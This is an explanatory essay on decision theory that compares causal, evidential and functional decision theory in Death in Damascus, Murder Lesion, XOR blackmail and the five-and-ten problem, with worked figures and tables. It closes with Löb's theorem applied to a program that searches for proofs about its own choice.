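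A CDT agent holds Death's location fixed when it compares the acts, but its opinion about that location depends on what it thinks it will do. If it is 90% sure that it will stay, it is 90% sure that Death is in Damascus, so staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. If it is 90% sure that it will flee, staying is worth $900 and fleeing $99. Let q be its credence that it will stay. The acts are equally good when

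1,000 × (1 − q) = 1,000 × q − 1

which gives q = 0.5005.

Andy Egan proposed Murder Lesion in 2007 as a counterexample to CDT. The figures here come from a later version that Joyce discussed. You have a gun aimed at the despot Alfred. Killing him would improve life in your country, but if you shoot and miss, he will make it much worse. One person in five has a brain lesion that strengthens their nerve and makes their hands tremble. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss. One in ten people without it shoot, and they always hit. Shooting is worth −30 if you have the lesion and +10 if you don't, and not shooting is worth 0.

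Out of 1,000 people, 160 shoot and have the lesion, while 80 shoot and don't, so two thirds of those who shoot have the lesion. Of the 760 who refrain, only 40 have it, or 5.3%. EDT values shooting at −16.7, so it recommends refraining.

Under CDT, shooting is worth 10 − 40 × P(lesion), which is positive if the agent thinks its chance of having the lesion is below 25%. That estimate again depends on what the agent expects to do.

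| Credence that it will shoot | Chance that it has the lesion | CDT value of shooting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.3% | +7.9 |
| 24% | 20% | +2 |
| 32.1% | 25% | 0 |
| 50% | 36% | −4.4 |
| 100% | 66.7% | −16.7 |

An agent that considers itself a typical member of the population starts in the second row. Egan thinks CDT implies that this agent should shoot, and that this is plainly wrong.

CDT's advice switches at a credence of 32.1%, but this figure depends on how common the lesion is. If the lesion is more common, a smaller inclination to shoot is enough to make shooting look dangerous.

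| Share of people with the lesion | Typical agent's credence that it will shoot | CDT's first recommendation | Credence at which CDT switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5% | Shoot | 83.7% |
| 10% | 17% | Shoot | 50.6% |
| 20% | 24% | Shoot | 32.1% |
| 30% | 31% | Refrain | 23.7% |
| 50% | 45% | Refrain | 9.6% |

If fewer than 4% of people have the lesion, even an agent that is certain it will shoot gives itself less than a 25% chance of having it, so CDT always recommends shooting. If more than 60% have it, CDT always recommends refraining. The case is unstable only between these limits.

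### Acts that survive the decision to perform them

Richard Jeffrey proposed that an agent should choose only *ratifiable* acts, which are acts that still look best given the beliefs the agent expects to have after deciding on them. He hoped this requirement would bring EDT closer to CDT. It seems to in Newcomb's problem, because someone who has decided on both boxes still prefers both, while someone who has decided on one box would rather take both and get the extra $1,000.

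In Death in Damascus, neither act is ratifiable. Once you have decided to stay, you are sure Death is in Damascus, so staying is worth $0 and fleeing $999. Once you have decided to flee, you are sure he is in Aleppo, so fleeing is worth −$1 and staying $1,000. In Murder Lesion, an agent that has decided to shoot thinks shooting is worth −16.7 and would rather refrain. An agent that has decided to refrain thinks shooting is worth 7.9 and would rather shoot.

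Joyce argues that leaving the choice to a random device doesn't work in Murder Lesion. Suppose the agent decides to shoot if a fair coin lands heads. The coin has nothing to do with the lesion, so the chance that the agent has it remains 20%. Shooting is then worth 2 and tossing the coin is worth only 1, so the agent would prefer to shoot without tossing it. The agent could also toss the coin and ignore the result.

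### Deliberation as repeated revision

When the agent calculates that shooting is worth more than refraining, it should become more confident that it will shoot, because it expects to act on such calculations. It should therefore also become more confident that it has the lesion. Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process that repeats this calculation and update.

1. The agent starts with a credence for each act and uses its beliefs to calculate each act's value.
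2. It averages these values, weighting each by its credence that it will perform the act. Skyrms called this average the value of the status quo.
3. It raises its credence in acts that are worth more than the status quo and lowers its credence in acts that are worth less.
4. It revises its beliefs about the world to fit its new credences, and begins again.

Deliberation ends when another round would change nothing. One of Skyrms's rules for the third step is

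new credence in A = old credence in A × U(A) / U(status quo)

The values must be positive for this to work, so we add 30 to every payoff in Murder Lesion. This affects how fast the agent's credence changes but not where it settles. At the start, shooting is worth 32, refraining is worth 30 and the status quo is worth 0.24 × 32 + 0.76 × 30 = 30.48. The agent's credence that it will shoot rises to 0.24 × 32 / 30.48, or 25.2%. Repeating this step gives the following results, with the value of shooting on the original scale.

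| Revisions made | Credence that it will shoot | Chance that it has the lesion | CDT value of shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 20% | 2 |
| 1 | 25.2% | 20.7% | 1.71 |
| 2 | 26.3% | 21.4% | 1.45 |
| 3 | 27.2% | 21.9% | 1.22 |
| 10 | 30.8% | 24.2% | 0.34 |
| Resting point | 32.1% | 25% | 0 |

In Murder Lesion, an agent that starts 60% sure it will shoot falls to 53.7% after one revision and eventually settles at the same resting point. In Death in Damascus, the resting point is a credence of 0.5005 that the agent will stay. The model assumes that agents have credences about their own acts, which Levi and Spohn would not allow.

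Joyce noticed that the fourth step is ambiguous. The table assumes what he calls free updating, in which the chance of the lesion given each act stays at 66.7% or 5.3% while the agent's credence in the acts changes. An agent that finds itself unusually inclined to shoot must then conclude that it would be that inclined with or without the lesion. Under constrained updating, the agent instead assumes that it is like everyone else, with a fixed 80% chance of shooting if it has the lesion and 10% if it doesn't. Its credence that it will shoot therefore always stays between 10% and 80%.

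Under constrained updating, the agent settles on a 25% credence that it has the lesion, so its credence that it will shoot is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 27.5%, however common the lesion is. The two methods give similar results here, but not in an earlier version of the case, where shooting is worth −10 or +10, 30% of people have the lesion, and 70% of those who have it shoot. There, free updating leaves the agent 60% sure that it will shoot, and constrained updating leaves it 40% sure.

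Joyce thinks that free updating suits people who believe their will is not bound by causes like the lesion, while constrained updating suits people who think of their acts as partly the lesion's effects. He prefers constrained updating but admits that he has no principled argument against free updating. Where deliberation settles therefore depends on how the agent believes its choices come about, which the description of the case leaves out.

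### Must CDT wait for equilibrium?

Joyce uses this model to answer Egan. He accepts that an agent should always evaluate its acts by its current beliefs, but says it should act on the result only if two conditions hold. The agent's beliefs must include all the available evidence about what its acts would cause, and the agent must be able to act on the evaluation while still expecting to do whatever is best.

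The agent that is 24% sure it will shoot fails both conditions. It has not yet taken its own preference for shooting into account, and it prefers to shoot only because it thinks it probably won't. Both conditions hold at what Joyce calls an equilibrium, where the agent's credence stops changing. Shooting and refraining are then worth the same, so CDT permits either. On this view, Egan was wrong to say that CDT tells the agent to shoot.

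The agent will still regret whatever it does, since neither act is ratifiable. Joyce replies that a ban on regrettable acts would be implausible when every act is regrettable. He also thinks the credences at equilibrium indicate the strength of the agent's motives, so an agent that is 27.5% sure it will shoot has stronger motives for refraining, although it doesn't judge refraining to be better.

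People who share Egan's intuition think that shooting is irrational, so they are unlikely to be satisfied with Joyce's weaker claim that a rational agent will lean against it. Even this claim depends on how the agent updates. In the earlier version of the case, an agent that updates freely will lean towards shooting.

Soares and Levinstein raise a different objection. They assume that a CDT agent at equilibrium in Death in Damascus will choose by something like a mental coin weighted to match its credences. It then flees almost half the time, and pays a dollar to die in Aleppo. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares worked, wrote in its announcement *New paper* (2017) that such an agent will "happily give up arbitrary amounts of utility in a pointless flight from Death."

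Suppose the agent values its life at $1,000 and fleeing costs c dollars. If c is less than 1,000, the agent flees with probability (1,000 − c) / 2,000, and at higher costs it never flees. Its average loss from paying to flee is greatest when c is $500, where it comes to $125. This maximum grows with the value the agent places on its life.

Joyce permits either act at equilibrium, so a CDT agent could also stay every time and never waste a dollar on fleeing. Soares and Levinstein think this would make its credences irrational, because someone who always stays should be more than 50.05% sure of staying. Joyce can reply that credences at equilibrium describe what people with the agent's motives tend to do, and that the agent need not expect to act in the same proportions. This is hard to reconcile with his requirement that the agent use all its evidence. If it notices that it always stays, it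 has learned where Death will be, and CDT will require it to flee.

Soares and Levinstein think the deeper problem shows up in Arif Ahmed's Random Coin case. Fleeing is now free, and a stranger offers to sell you a random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether you will buy the coin but not how it will land. If you don't buy it, you will certainly die. If you buy it and let it choose your city, you have a 50% chance of surviving, which makes buying it worth $499. Yet CDT advises against buying it. At equilibrium, you think Death is equally likely to be in either city, so you value going to each at $500. The coin would only send you to one of them and costs $1, so buying it looks worse than choosing a city yourself.

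The agent gives each city a value of $500 even though it knows that it will die if it picks one itself. A CDT advocate can answer that one of the two cities is safe, and that buying the coin doesn't make either city safer. Still, CDT seems less plausible here than in Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers can say that the predictor gave them a worse set of boxes, but the agent in Random Coin knows that it can improve its chances of survival by buying the coin.

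Soares and Levinstein also offer a case, Death on Olympus, in which CDT goes wrong for reasons that don't depend on equilibrium. You can stay in Damascus, flee to Aleppo for free or climb Mount Olympus, and Death is again a perfect predictor. Climbing is expensive, but if you die on Olympus you get to speak to the gods.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
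| Flee to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Fleeing and staying both dominate climbing, so every standard version of CDT rules out the climb, and a CDT agent dies with $0. EDT and FDT recommend climbing, and agents who follow them get $500. This looks like a stronger objection to CDT than Random Coin, because it doesn't depend on what an agent does when it is indifferent. But it will not persuade convinced two-boxers, who already accept that a dominated act can leave people richer when someone has predicted it.

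### Self-examination in Newcomb's problem

An EDT agent that deliberates by repeated revision can get stuck while almost sure to take one box. This happens because Skyrms assumed that the chance of a full box given one-boxing and the chance given two-boxing become equal only as the agent becomes certain of either choice. An agent that begins nearly certain that it will take both boxes instead becomes fully certain of it.

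Eells replied with a model in which agents also feel an urgency to act, and so move on from states of indecision. Huttegger objects that a tendency to hurry or procrastinate isn't part of a person's beliefs or preferences about the outcomes, so Eells has in effect proposed a new decision theory. It is also unclear whether urgency would favour taking two boxes over one.

Huttegger instead drops Skyrms's assumption that the gap depends on how certain the agent is of its choice. In his model, the agent tracks its credence that it will take both boxes and the chance of a full box given each act. Its credence moves towards whichever act currently looks better, as before. Meanwhile, the two chances move towards each other because the agent is learning about its own inclinations, and once equal they stay equal.

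Suppose the chances start at 90% given one-boxing and 10% given two-boxing, and that each round of reflection halves the gap, a rate chosen only for illustration. At first the agent leans strongly towards one box. After nine rounds the gap is 0.16 percentage points, and one-boxing still looks better by about $560. After ten rounds the gap is 0.08 points, and two-boxing looks better by about $220. From then on, the agent becomes steadily more confident that it will take both boxes.

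It doesn't matter how fast the gap closes or how far the agent first leans towards one box, as long as reflection continues until the gap is below 0.1 percentage points. If reflection stops too early, or if the agent lacks what Huttegger calls integrity, it may take one box. He argues that Skyrms's state of indecision is fragile, because any further narrowing of the gap would tip the agent towards two-boxing.

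The argument is sound, but its conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the gap closes. Given that assumption, two-boxing follows from dominance. Huttegger's contribution is to show that an agent following EDT's own recommendations won't get stuck before it reaches two-boxing.

### Self-examination in Damascus

Where neither act dominates, closing the gap doesn't settle what to do. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, applies Huttegger's model to a woman called Tereza, who values her survival at 10 and can flee to Aleppo at a cost of 1. Let a be the chance that Death is in Aleppo if she stays, and b the chance that he is there if she flees. EDT's values are:

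- Staying: 10a
- Fleeing: 9(1 − b) − b = 9 − 10b

The expected values of staying and fleeing are equal when a + b = 0.9. EDT recommends staying if the sum is larger and fleeing if it is smaller. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, a is 0.01 and b is 0.99. The sum is 1, so EDT initially recommends staying, which has an expected value of 0.1, compared with −0.9 for fleeing.

As Tereza comes to know her own mind, a and b must become equal, but Huttegger's model doesn't specify the value at which they meet. Khan thinks the most plausible value is their average. Both figures reflect how reliable Death is, so there is no reason to trust one more than the other. At the average, 0.5, staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4, so Tereza stays. As a and b move to their average, they change by equal amounts in opposite directions, so their sum stays the same and EDT's recommendation doesn't change.

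Other paths can reverse the recommendation. If a stays at 0.01 and b falls to meet it, Tereza ends up nearly sure that Death is in Damascus. Staying is then worth 0.1 and fleeing 8.9, so she flees. If b stays at 0.99 and a rises to meet it, she stays. Khan mentions a one-sided adjustment like this and rejects it as not particularly rational. But all of these paths are compatible with the requirement that self-knowledge screen off the act from Death's location.

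Khan shows that this difference between the cases is general. If survival is worth s, death is worth d and fleeing costs c, the acts are equally good when the two chances add up to (s − d − c) / (s − d). Closing the gap between the chances doesn't determine whether their sum ends up above or below this value. In Newcomb's problem, the acts are equally good when the *difference* between the two chances is c / (s − d), where s and d are now the values of a full and an empty box and c is the small prize. With the usual prizes this is 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. Any process that closes the gap eventually brings the difference below 0.001, so all such processes lead to two-boxing.

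Khan asks whether EDT can be made to agree with Joyce's deliberating CDT agent, which ends up undecided. She reports that this agent's final credence that it will flee is 0.474. Her payoffs and a 99% accurate predictor seem to give about 0.449 instead, because the agent is indifferent when the chance that Death is in Aleppo is 0.45. On either figure, an EDT agent would reach the same state only if its chances and its credence happened to change at exactly the right relative speeds. Khan concludes that the metatickle approach has not reconciled EDT and CDT in cases like this.

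Oddly, though, Tereza, the agent she describes, ends up certain that she will stay in Damascus while thinking it only 50% likely that Death, who is right 99% of the time, is there. If she took her growing confidence that she would stay as evidence of where Death is, she should expect to find him in Damascus, and fleeing would start to look better. An EDT agent whose act tells it nothing more about Death's location calculates exactly as a CDT agent does, so it would be in the same unstable position. Huttegger suggests something similar for Newcomb's problem, where an agent that is certain of taking both boxes could also become certain that the opaque box is empty. If the tickle worked like this in Damascus, EDT and CDT might agree, but only in that neither would settle on a recommendation.

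In Murder Lesion, an EDT agent initially assigns a 66.7% probability to having the lesion if it shoots and 5.3% if it refrains. Its choice also depends on the value at which these probabilities converge. If self-knowledge brings both to their average of 36%, shooting is worth −4.4 and the agent refrains. If it brings both to the population's 20%, shooting is worth 2 and the agent shoots.

### Where the lesion acts

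Murder Lesion also causes trouble for FDT, which treats the lesion, like the one in the smoking case, as something that doesn't depend on the agent's choice. The journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes Murder Lesion as an alleged counterexample to FDT and replies that FDT gives the right verdict when the case is correctly spelled out. Soares and Levinstein treat the smoking lesion similarly. They prefer not to use it against EDT, partly because it requires an agent that is uncertain about its own desires.

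They also discuss Psychopath Button, another of Egan's cases, where the answer may depend on what being a psychopath means. You can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but you are confident that only a psychopath would press it, and you would much rather live in a world with psychopaths than die. If being a psychopath means being disposed to do such things, then whether you are one depends on your decision function, and FDT tells you not to press. If psychopathy is instead a separate condition that partly controls what you do, the case has the same structure as Murder Lesion.

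The usual description of Murder Lesion leaves out how the lesion gets people to shoot and how much of this they can notice. There are at least four ways to fill in these details.

- The lesion might affect only whether people can go through with a decision to shoot. Suppose that everyone tries, and that 80% of those with the lesion and 10% of the others manage it. Trying is then worth 0.2 × 0.8 × (−30) + 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = −4. The decision to try is no evidence of the lesion, so all three theories recommend refraining, and the decision is stable.
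- The agent might be able to feel whether it has the nerve. If it does, its chance of having the lesion is two thirds whichever act it expects to choose. Shooting is worth −16.7, and all three theories again recommend refraining.
- The lesion might make no difference to people who follow a decision theory, as Sjölander argued about the smoking lesion. The agent's chance of having it is then 20% however the agent decides. Shooting is worth 2, and all three theories recommend it.
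- The lesion might sway the agent's decision without the agent noticing. Only then is a decision to shoot further evidence of the lesion, with CDT's advice changing as the agent predicts itself while EDT recommends refraining.

The complaint that the case needs more detail is fair, because Egan's intuition that you should obviously refrain may come from imagining someone who can feel how steady their nerve is, or whose hand might fail them. CDT also recommends that this person refrain. But the complaint doesn't show that the case is incoherent. The last description is consistent, and an agent that fits it is like the partly rational agent for whom Lewis thought a decision theory should also work.

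Death in Damascus is harder to dissolve in this way. Death needs only a good model of how the agent decides, so an agent that knew its desires and decision rule perfectly could still face him. A CDT agent with this self-knowledge would have more trouble than an ignorant one, because it could not settle on either city without concluding that Death would be there.

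## Blackmail when the agent knows whether it would pay

Death's perfect predictions cause trouble mainly for CDT agents, but a predictor who sends letters can cause similar trouble for EDT agents. The standard example is XOR blackmail, where XOR ("exclusive or") means that exactly one of two statements is true.

### A letter about termites

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but famously honest predictor checks the house and works out how she would respond to a letter. He sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or she will pay him $1,000 after reading it. The letter explains this rule. Suppose the predictor never makes a mistake and the letter arrives.

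If she pays, the house has no termites and she loses $1,000. If she refuses, it has termites and she loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying.

CDT recommends refusing. If p is her probability that the house has termites, her expected loss is p × $1,000,000 if she refuses and $1,000 more if she pays, because paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites.

FDT also recommends refusing, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what agents who refused, and have termites, think would have happened if they had paid. The CDT agent thinks the letter would still have come, the termites would still be there and the $1,000 would be gone, which would mean that a perfect predictor had made a mistake. The FDT agent thinks the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter. The agent would still have termites, so it doesn't wish it had been the sort of agent that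 pays.

Suppose that 1% of houses have termites, and compare 1,000 homeowners who would all pay with 1,000 who would all refuse.

| | Letters received | Paid to the predictor | Termite damage | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone would pay | 990 | $990,000 | $10,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Everyone would refuse | 10 | $0 | $10,000,000 | $10,000 |

Among people who receive a letter, each payer loses only $1,000 and each refuser loses $1,000,000. This comparison leaves out the ten payers who have termites and never got a letter, so it doesn't show that paying works, though an advocate of EDT might cite it as evidence. When everyone is counted, payers and refusers have the same number of infested houses, and the payers have also given away $990,000.

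In LessWrong's *termite dilemma* entry, Yudkowsky objects to calling this blackmail, since the predictor didn't put the termites there. People who refuse to pay get a free warning that they have termites. The predictor might send them the letter only to maintain his reputation with the people who pay.

EDT recommends paying even if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose he is right 99% of the time about both payers and refusers. A homeowner who refuses then has a 50% chance of having termites, and one who pays has a chance of about 0.01%. Under EDT, refusing is worth −$500,000 and paying is worth about −$1,100. With these payoffs, EDT recommends paying whenever the predictor is right more than about 51.3% of the time.

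### When she knows what she usually does

These calculations assume that the homeowner doesn't know how she responds to such letters. Suppose instead that she knows her policy but occasionally explores by doing the opposite at random, as in Demski's argument about Newcomb's problem. The predictor foresees her policy but not these deviations.

If she knows that she is a payer, she can infer from the letter that the house has no termites. Refusing this once would save her $1,000 without affecting the house, so EDT recommends refusing. The letter would then be false, but only because the predictor was wrong about her. If she knows that she is a refuser, she can infer that the house has termites. Paying would only add $1,000 to her loss, so she has no reason to change. An EDT agent that knows its policy therefore refuses, as a CDT agent does.

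If the predictor foresees every deviation, the letter is always true. Paying then means there are no termites, whatever she usually does, so EDT again recommends paying. The table also includes a predictor who foresees one deviation in 100.

| Deviations the predictor foresees | Her known policy | Chance of termites if she pays | Chance of termites if she refuses | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
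| None | Pay | 0% | 0% | Refusing |
| None | Refuse | 100% | 100% | Refusing |
| 1 in 100 | Pay | 0% | 0.01% | Refusing |
| 1 in 100 | Refuse | 50% | 100% | Paying |
| All | Pay | 0% | 100% | Paying |
| All | Refuse | 0% | 100% | Paying |

When the predictor foresees one deviation in 100, neither policy is stable. A payer would rather refuse, because payers who get the letter almost always have sound houses. A refuser would rather pay, because sound houses are so common that even rare foreseen payments lead to as many letters as termites do. With these figures, paying is stable if the predictor foresees more than about 9% of deviations, and refusing is stable only if he foresees fewer than about one in 100,000.

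If the predictor can't foresee deviations from the agent's policy, knowing that policy costs an EDT agent the million in Newcomb's problem but saves it $990 on average in XOR blackmail. No intermediate predictor makes EDT both take one box and refuse to pay, as FDT recommends. One-boxing is stable only if the predictor foresees more than one deviation in 1,000, and at that accuracy an agent whose policy is to refuse already prefers to pay.

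### Why a craving no longer helps

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the tickle defence doesn't help an EDT agent here, even if she has perfect self-knowledge. They are right if the predictor is perfect, because the letter then guarantees that she has termites if and only if she refuses. Whatever else she learns about her urges, beliefs or decision rule, the chance of termites is still 0% given paying and 100% given refusing, as long as both acts remain possible, so no such fact can screen off her choice from the termites.

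*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) applies the same idea to the smoking lesion. An honest and all-knowing predictor tells the agent that either it has the lesion and will smoke, or it doesn't have the lesion and won't smoke. With the payoffs used earlier, EDT values smoking at $11,000 and refraining at $990,000. A strong craving would be evidence that the agent has the lesion and will therefore smoke. But refraining would still imply that it doesn't have the lesion, so EDT would still recommend refraining.

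Requiring the act to be ratifiable doesn't help either. Once the homeowner has decided to pay, she still believes that refusing would mean she has termites, so paying still looks best. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an EDT agent refuses only if its probability of paying is zero, in which case it can't consider paying at all. They cite Joyce's complaint that a theory of rational choice can't be right if it gives good results only after someone else has identified the best act and convinced the agent that it will choose that act.

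They also say in a footnote that replacing the perfect predictor with a fallible one would be trivial. This is true for an agent that doesn't know its policy. For an agent that does, the kind of mistake the predictor makes matters, because a predictor who misses the agent's deviations gives it a reason to refuse to pay. Their claim about perfect self-knowledge therefore depends on the assumption of a perfect predictor, which they present as a simplification.

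Self-knowledge can also cause a CDT agent to pay if the agent follows Demski's Law of Logical Causality. Under this law, an event counts as an effect of an act if learning about the event would change the act's probability. A commenter, tetraspace grouping, asked whether the law was why Demski had claimed that such an agent pays. Once the letter has arrived, learning that there are termites would make the agent certain that it won't pay, and learning that there are none would make it certain that it will. The agent therefore treats the termites as an effect of refusing, and CDT recommends paying to prevent them. This is a serious problem for the proposal, since the agent has no more control over the infestation than over the smoking lesion.

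### The trader and the researcher

The case first appeared with an artificial agent in place of the homeowner. Fallenstein (2014), in *Exploiting EDT*, wanted a better objection to EDT than the smoking lesion. The agent trades on the stock market and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would force a chief executive to resign and cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher who has the agent's source code finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay her $100 million if she asked. She e-mails the agent only if there is no scandal and it would pay, or there is a scandal and it wouldn't.

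An EDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better news than losing $150 million. Without the e-mails, the possible scandal costs the agent $600,000 on average, so the researcher's information would be worth at most that much if she sold it to the agent. By sending e-mails, she collects $100 million 99.6% of the time and raises the agent's average loss to $100.2 million.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) presents the same case as one where Eells's appeal to self-knowledge doesn't apply. Demski had tried out a version of the tickle defence in a comment on Fallenstein's post.

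1. Suppose that EDT does recommend paying. The agent can work this out, so it knows that it is the type of agent that pays.
2. It can therefore infer that the researcher predicted it would pay.
3. This knowledge screens off its act from the prediction. If it imagines refusing, it still thinks that the researcher expected payment.
4. Refusing is then no longer evidence of a scandal, and it saves $100 million. So the agent refuses, which contradicts the supposition.

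Demski found this argument implausible. When the agent imagines refusing, it may imagine a world in which the argument for paying fails and the researcher knew this. In that world, she sent the e-mail because there is a scandal. What the agent infers from refusing therefore depends on how it reasons about an action it may already have proved it won't take.

His more technical version used an agent with a chicken rule, which makes it do something else if it ever proves what it will do. Such an agent can't prove that it will pay, because it can't rule out that the chicken rule will make it refuse. But it knows that the researcher's prediction is correct, so refusing still implies a scandal, and the agent pays. Demski concluded that the tickle defence fails because of the chicken rule.

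The defence seems to fail because of the researcher's accuracy. The chicken rule prevents the agent from being certain that it will pay, so that it can still assign a value to refusing. But the agent can be 99.9% confident that it will pay and reach the same conclusion, as long as it believes the researcher would have foreseen even the unlikely refusal. If she might have missed the refusal, the fourth step of the tickle argument would work for an agent with a chicken rule too.

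### Choosing before the letter arrives

Demski also pointed out that an EDT agent that knew about the researcher's plan in advance would block her calls and send her e-mails to the spam folder. Blocking her costs nothing and prevents an average loss of $99.6 million. He thought this less pathological than paying, though still an odd way of managing the news. Fallenstein agreed and saw it as a sign that EDT is unstable, since an EDT agent would rather be unable to follow EDT later. CDT is unstable in the same way in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent would pay for a potion that made it unable to lift more than one box, if it could drink the potion before the predictor made the forecast.

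An updateless EDT agent chooses a policy using the beliefs it had before the letter arrived. At that point its policy was no evidence about termites, so there is no evidential link to block. Paying has an expected loss of $10,990 and refusing $10,000, so the agent refuses, whatever it knows about its policy. Suppose it knows that it normally refuses and considers switching to paying. If the predictor foresees the switch, paying costs $990 more on average. If he doesn't, the letter still comes only when there are termites, and paying costs $10 more on average. We therefore need to specify less about an agent's self-knowledge in XOR blackmail if the agent is updateless.

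Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, suggests that a predictor who simulates ordinary agents can push them towards this way of reasoning. Like the participant in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem, such an agent has to reason without knowing whether it is the simulation.

How far this holds depends on how the agent estimates its chance of being the simulation. Suppose the predictor always simulates the homeowner reading the letter, and that both she and the simulation want the real homeowner to lose as little as possible. Somebody then reads the letter whether or not the house has termites. If she concludes from this that reading it gives her no evidence about termites, their probability stays at 1% and EDT recommends refusing, which again saves an expected $990.

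Alternatively, she might think she is equally likely to be any of the people who read such letters. If 1,000 homeowners all pay, there are 1,000 simulated readings and 990 real ones, and 10 of these 1,990 readings (0.5%) concern an infested house. If they all refuse, there are 1,010 readings, and 20 of them (2%) concern an infested house. The difference of 1.5 percentage points is worth about $14,800 to her, so EDT still recommends paying.

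### Threats sent only to people who would pay

In ordinary blackmail, unlike in the termite case, paying prevents the harm. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if published. She can start a program that will publish it after 24 hours unless the victim sends her $1,000. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

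Once the threat arrives, EDT and CDT both recommend paying, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. Self-knowledge doesn't affect this recommendation, because it doesn't change what the payment does. A perfect predictor threatens EDT and CDT agents because they would pay, and leaves FDT agents alone because they would refuse. Before any threat arrives, EDT and CDT agents would both pay to bind themselves to refuse.

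In a critique of FDT, the philosopher Schwarz calls it standard lore that being irrational is sometimes better, and his first example is blackmail. On that view, people known to refuse to pay are better off, but this doesn't show that refusing is rational for someone who has already received the threat. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent should make the choice it would have wanted to commit itself to.

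Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT agent refuses to pay even when it receives a threat by mistake, if such mistakes are rare enough. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly threatens 0.09% of refusers. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent that has been threatened refuses, though it will lose $1,000,000. Paying becomes the better policy once the blackmailer threatens more than 0.1% of refusers. They give 0.011% as an error rate at which their agent would pay, which is presumably a slip for 0.11%.

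An agent that believes it would refuse to pay should become less confident of this when it receives a threat. Suppose it was 99% sure that it would refuse. Out of 100,000 agents in its position, 1,000 would pay, and the blackmailer threatens all of them. She also threatens 89 of the 99,000 refusers. A threatened agent should therefore be about 92% sure that it will pay. To still think it would probably refuse, it would need to have been at least 99.91% sure beforehand.

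If the agent is certain that it refuses, for example because it has read its own program, it should instead doubt that the blackmailer predicts anything. If it initially thought there was a 1% chance that she threatens everyone without predicting, it should be about 92% sure of this after receiving a threat.

This possibility is a problem for FDT, which evaluates the policy of refusing using the agent's beliefs from before the threat. With a 1% chance that the blackmailer threatens everyone, refusers receive threats about 1.09% of the time and lose almost $10,900 on average, so FDT recommends paying. With an error rate of 0.09%, even a one in 10,000 chance that she threatens everyone makes paying as good as refusing. The agent in this example refuses only if it is extremely sure that refusing will deter her.

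The margin in favor of refusing is much wider when the demand is large compared with the damage. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who threatens to release a computer virus unless a trading agent pays her $100 million within a day. The virus would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. If the agent would lose exactly $150 million, refusing is the better policy unless she threatens more than two thirds of the agents who would refuse.

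If the blackmailer predicts perfectly by running a simulation, an agent that knows it refuses can conclude from a threat that it is the simulation, because the real agent will never receive one. If it cares about the real agent, CDT recommends refusing, since this causes the blackmailer to leave the real agent alone. An agent that knows it pays can't draw this conclusion, because both it and its simulation receive threats. If it thinks there is an even chance that it is the real one, CDT recommends paying. CDT therefore gives each agent a good reason to do what it already knew it would do, even though both received the same threat.

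## The five-and-ten problem for a program that can prove its own output

The five-and-ten problem has no predictor, unlike the blackmail cases, where an agent's knowledge of its own policy matters because someone else has predicted what it will do. A program that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It has its own source code and a complete description of its surroundings. It should take the $10, but *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows that such a program can reason without any logical mistake and still take the $5.

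### A program that searches for proofs

An EDT agent that is certain it will take the $5 can't value taking the $10, because its formula divides by zero. A program that works by logic avoids the division by looking for proofs of statements such as "if I take the $10, I get $10" and comparing the payoffs in the statements it has proved. Demski and Garrabrant's example works roughly as follows. A is the bill the agent takes, U is the amount it receives, and x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.

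```
Agent:
    search for a long but limited time for a proof of
        "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y"
    if a proof turns up in which x is greater than y:
        take the $5
    otherwise:
        take the $10

World:
    if A = 5:   U = 5
    if A = 10:  U = 10
```

A standard programming trick lets each program refer to its own code and to the other's. Since the $5 bill is worth less, one would expect the agent to find no proof that taking the $5 pays more, and to take the $10 by default.

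### Löb's theorem

That expectation is wrong because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal proof systems such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. By Löb's theorem, if such a system can prove "if there is a proof of P in the system, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P itself.

A consistent system can't prove that every statement it has a proof of is true, even though we expect this to hold. If it could prove "if there is a proof that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", Löb's theorem would let it prove that 0 = 1. It follows that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency, which Kurt Gödel had already shown.

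So for most unproved statements, a system can't establish in advance that a proof would guarantee their truth. Statements about what the agent will do can be an exception, because the agent acts on the proofs it finds.

### Proving that the $10 bill is worthless

Let P be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of P that the agent's search can reach.
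2. The search finds it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent's code makes it take the $5.
3. The world's code then pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so "A = 10" is false. In formal logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows the "then". So "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true as well.
5. Therefore, if there is a proof of P, P is true.
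6. The first five steps use nothing except the code of the two programs, so the agent's proof system can carry them out. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P.
7. The search finds this proof, and the agent takes the $5.

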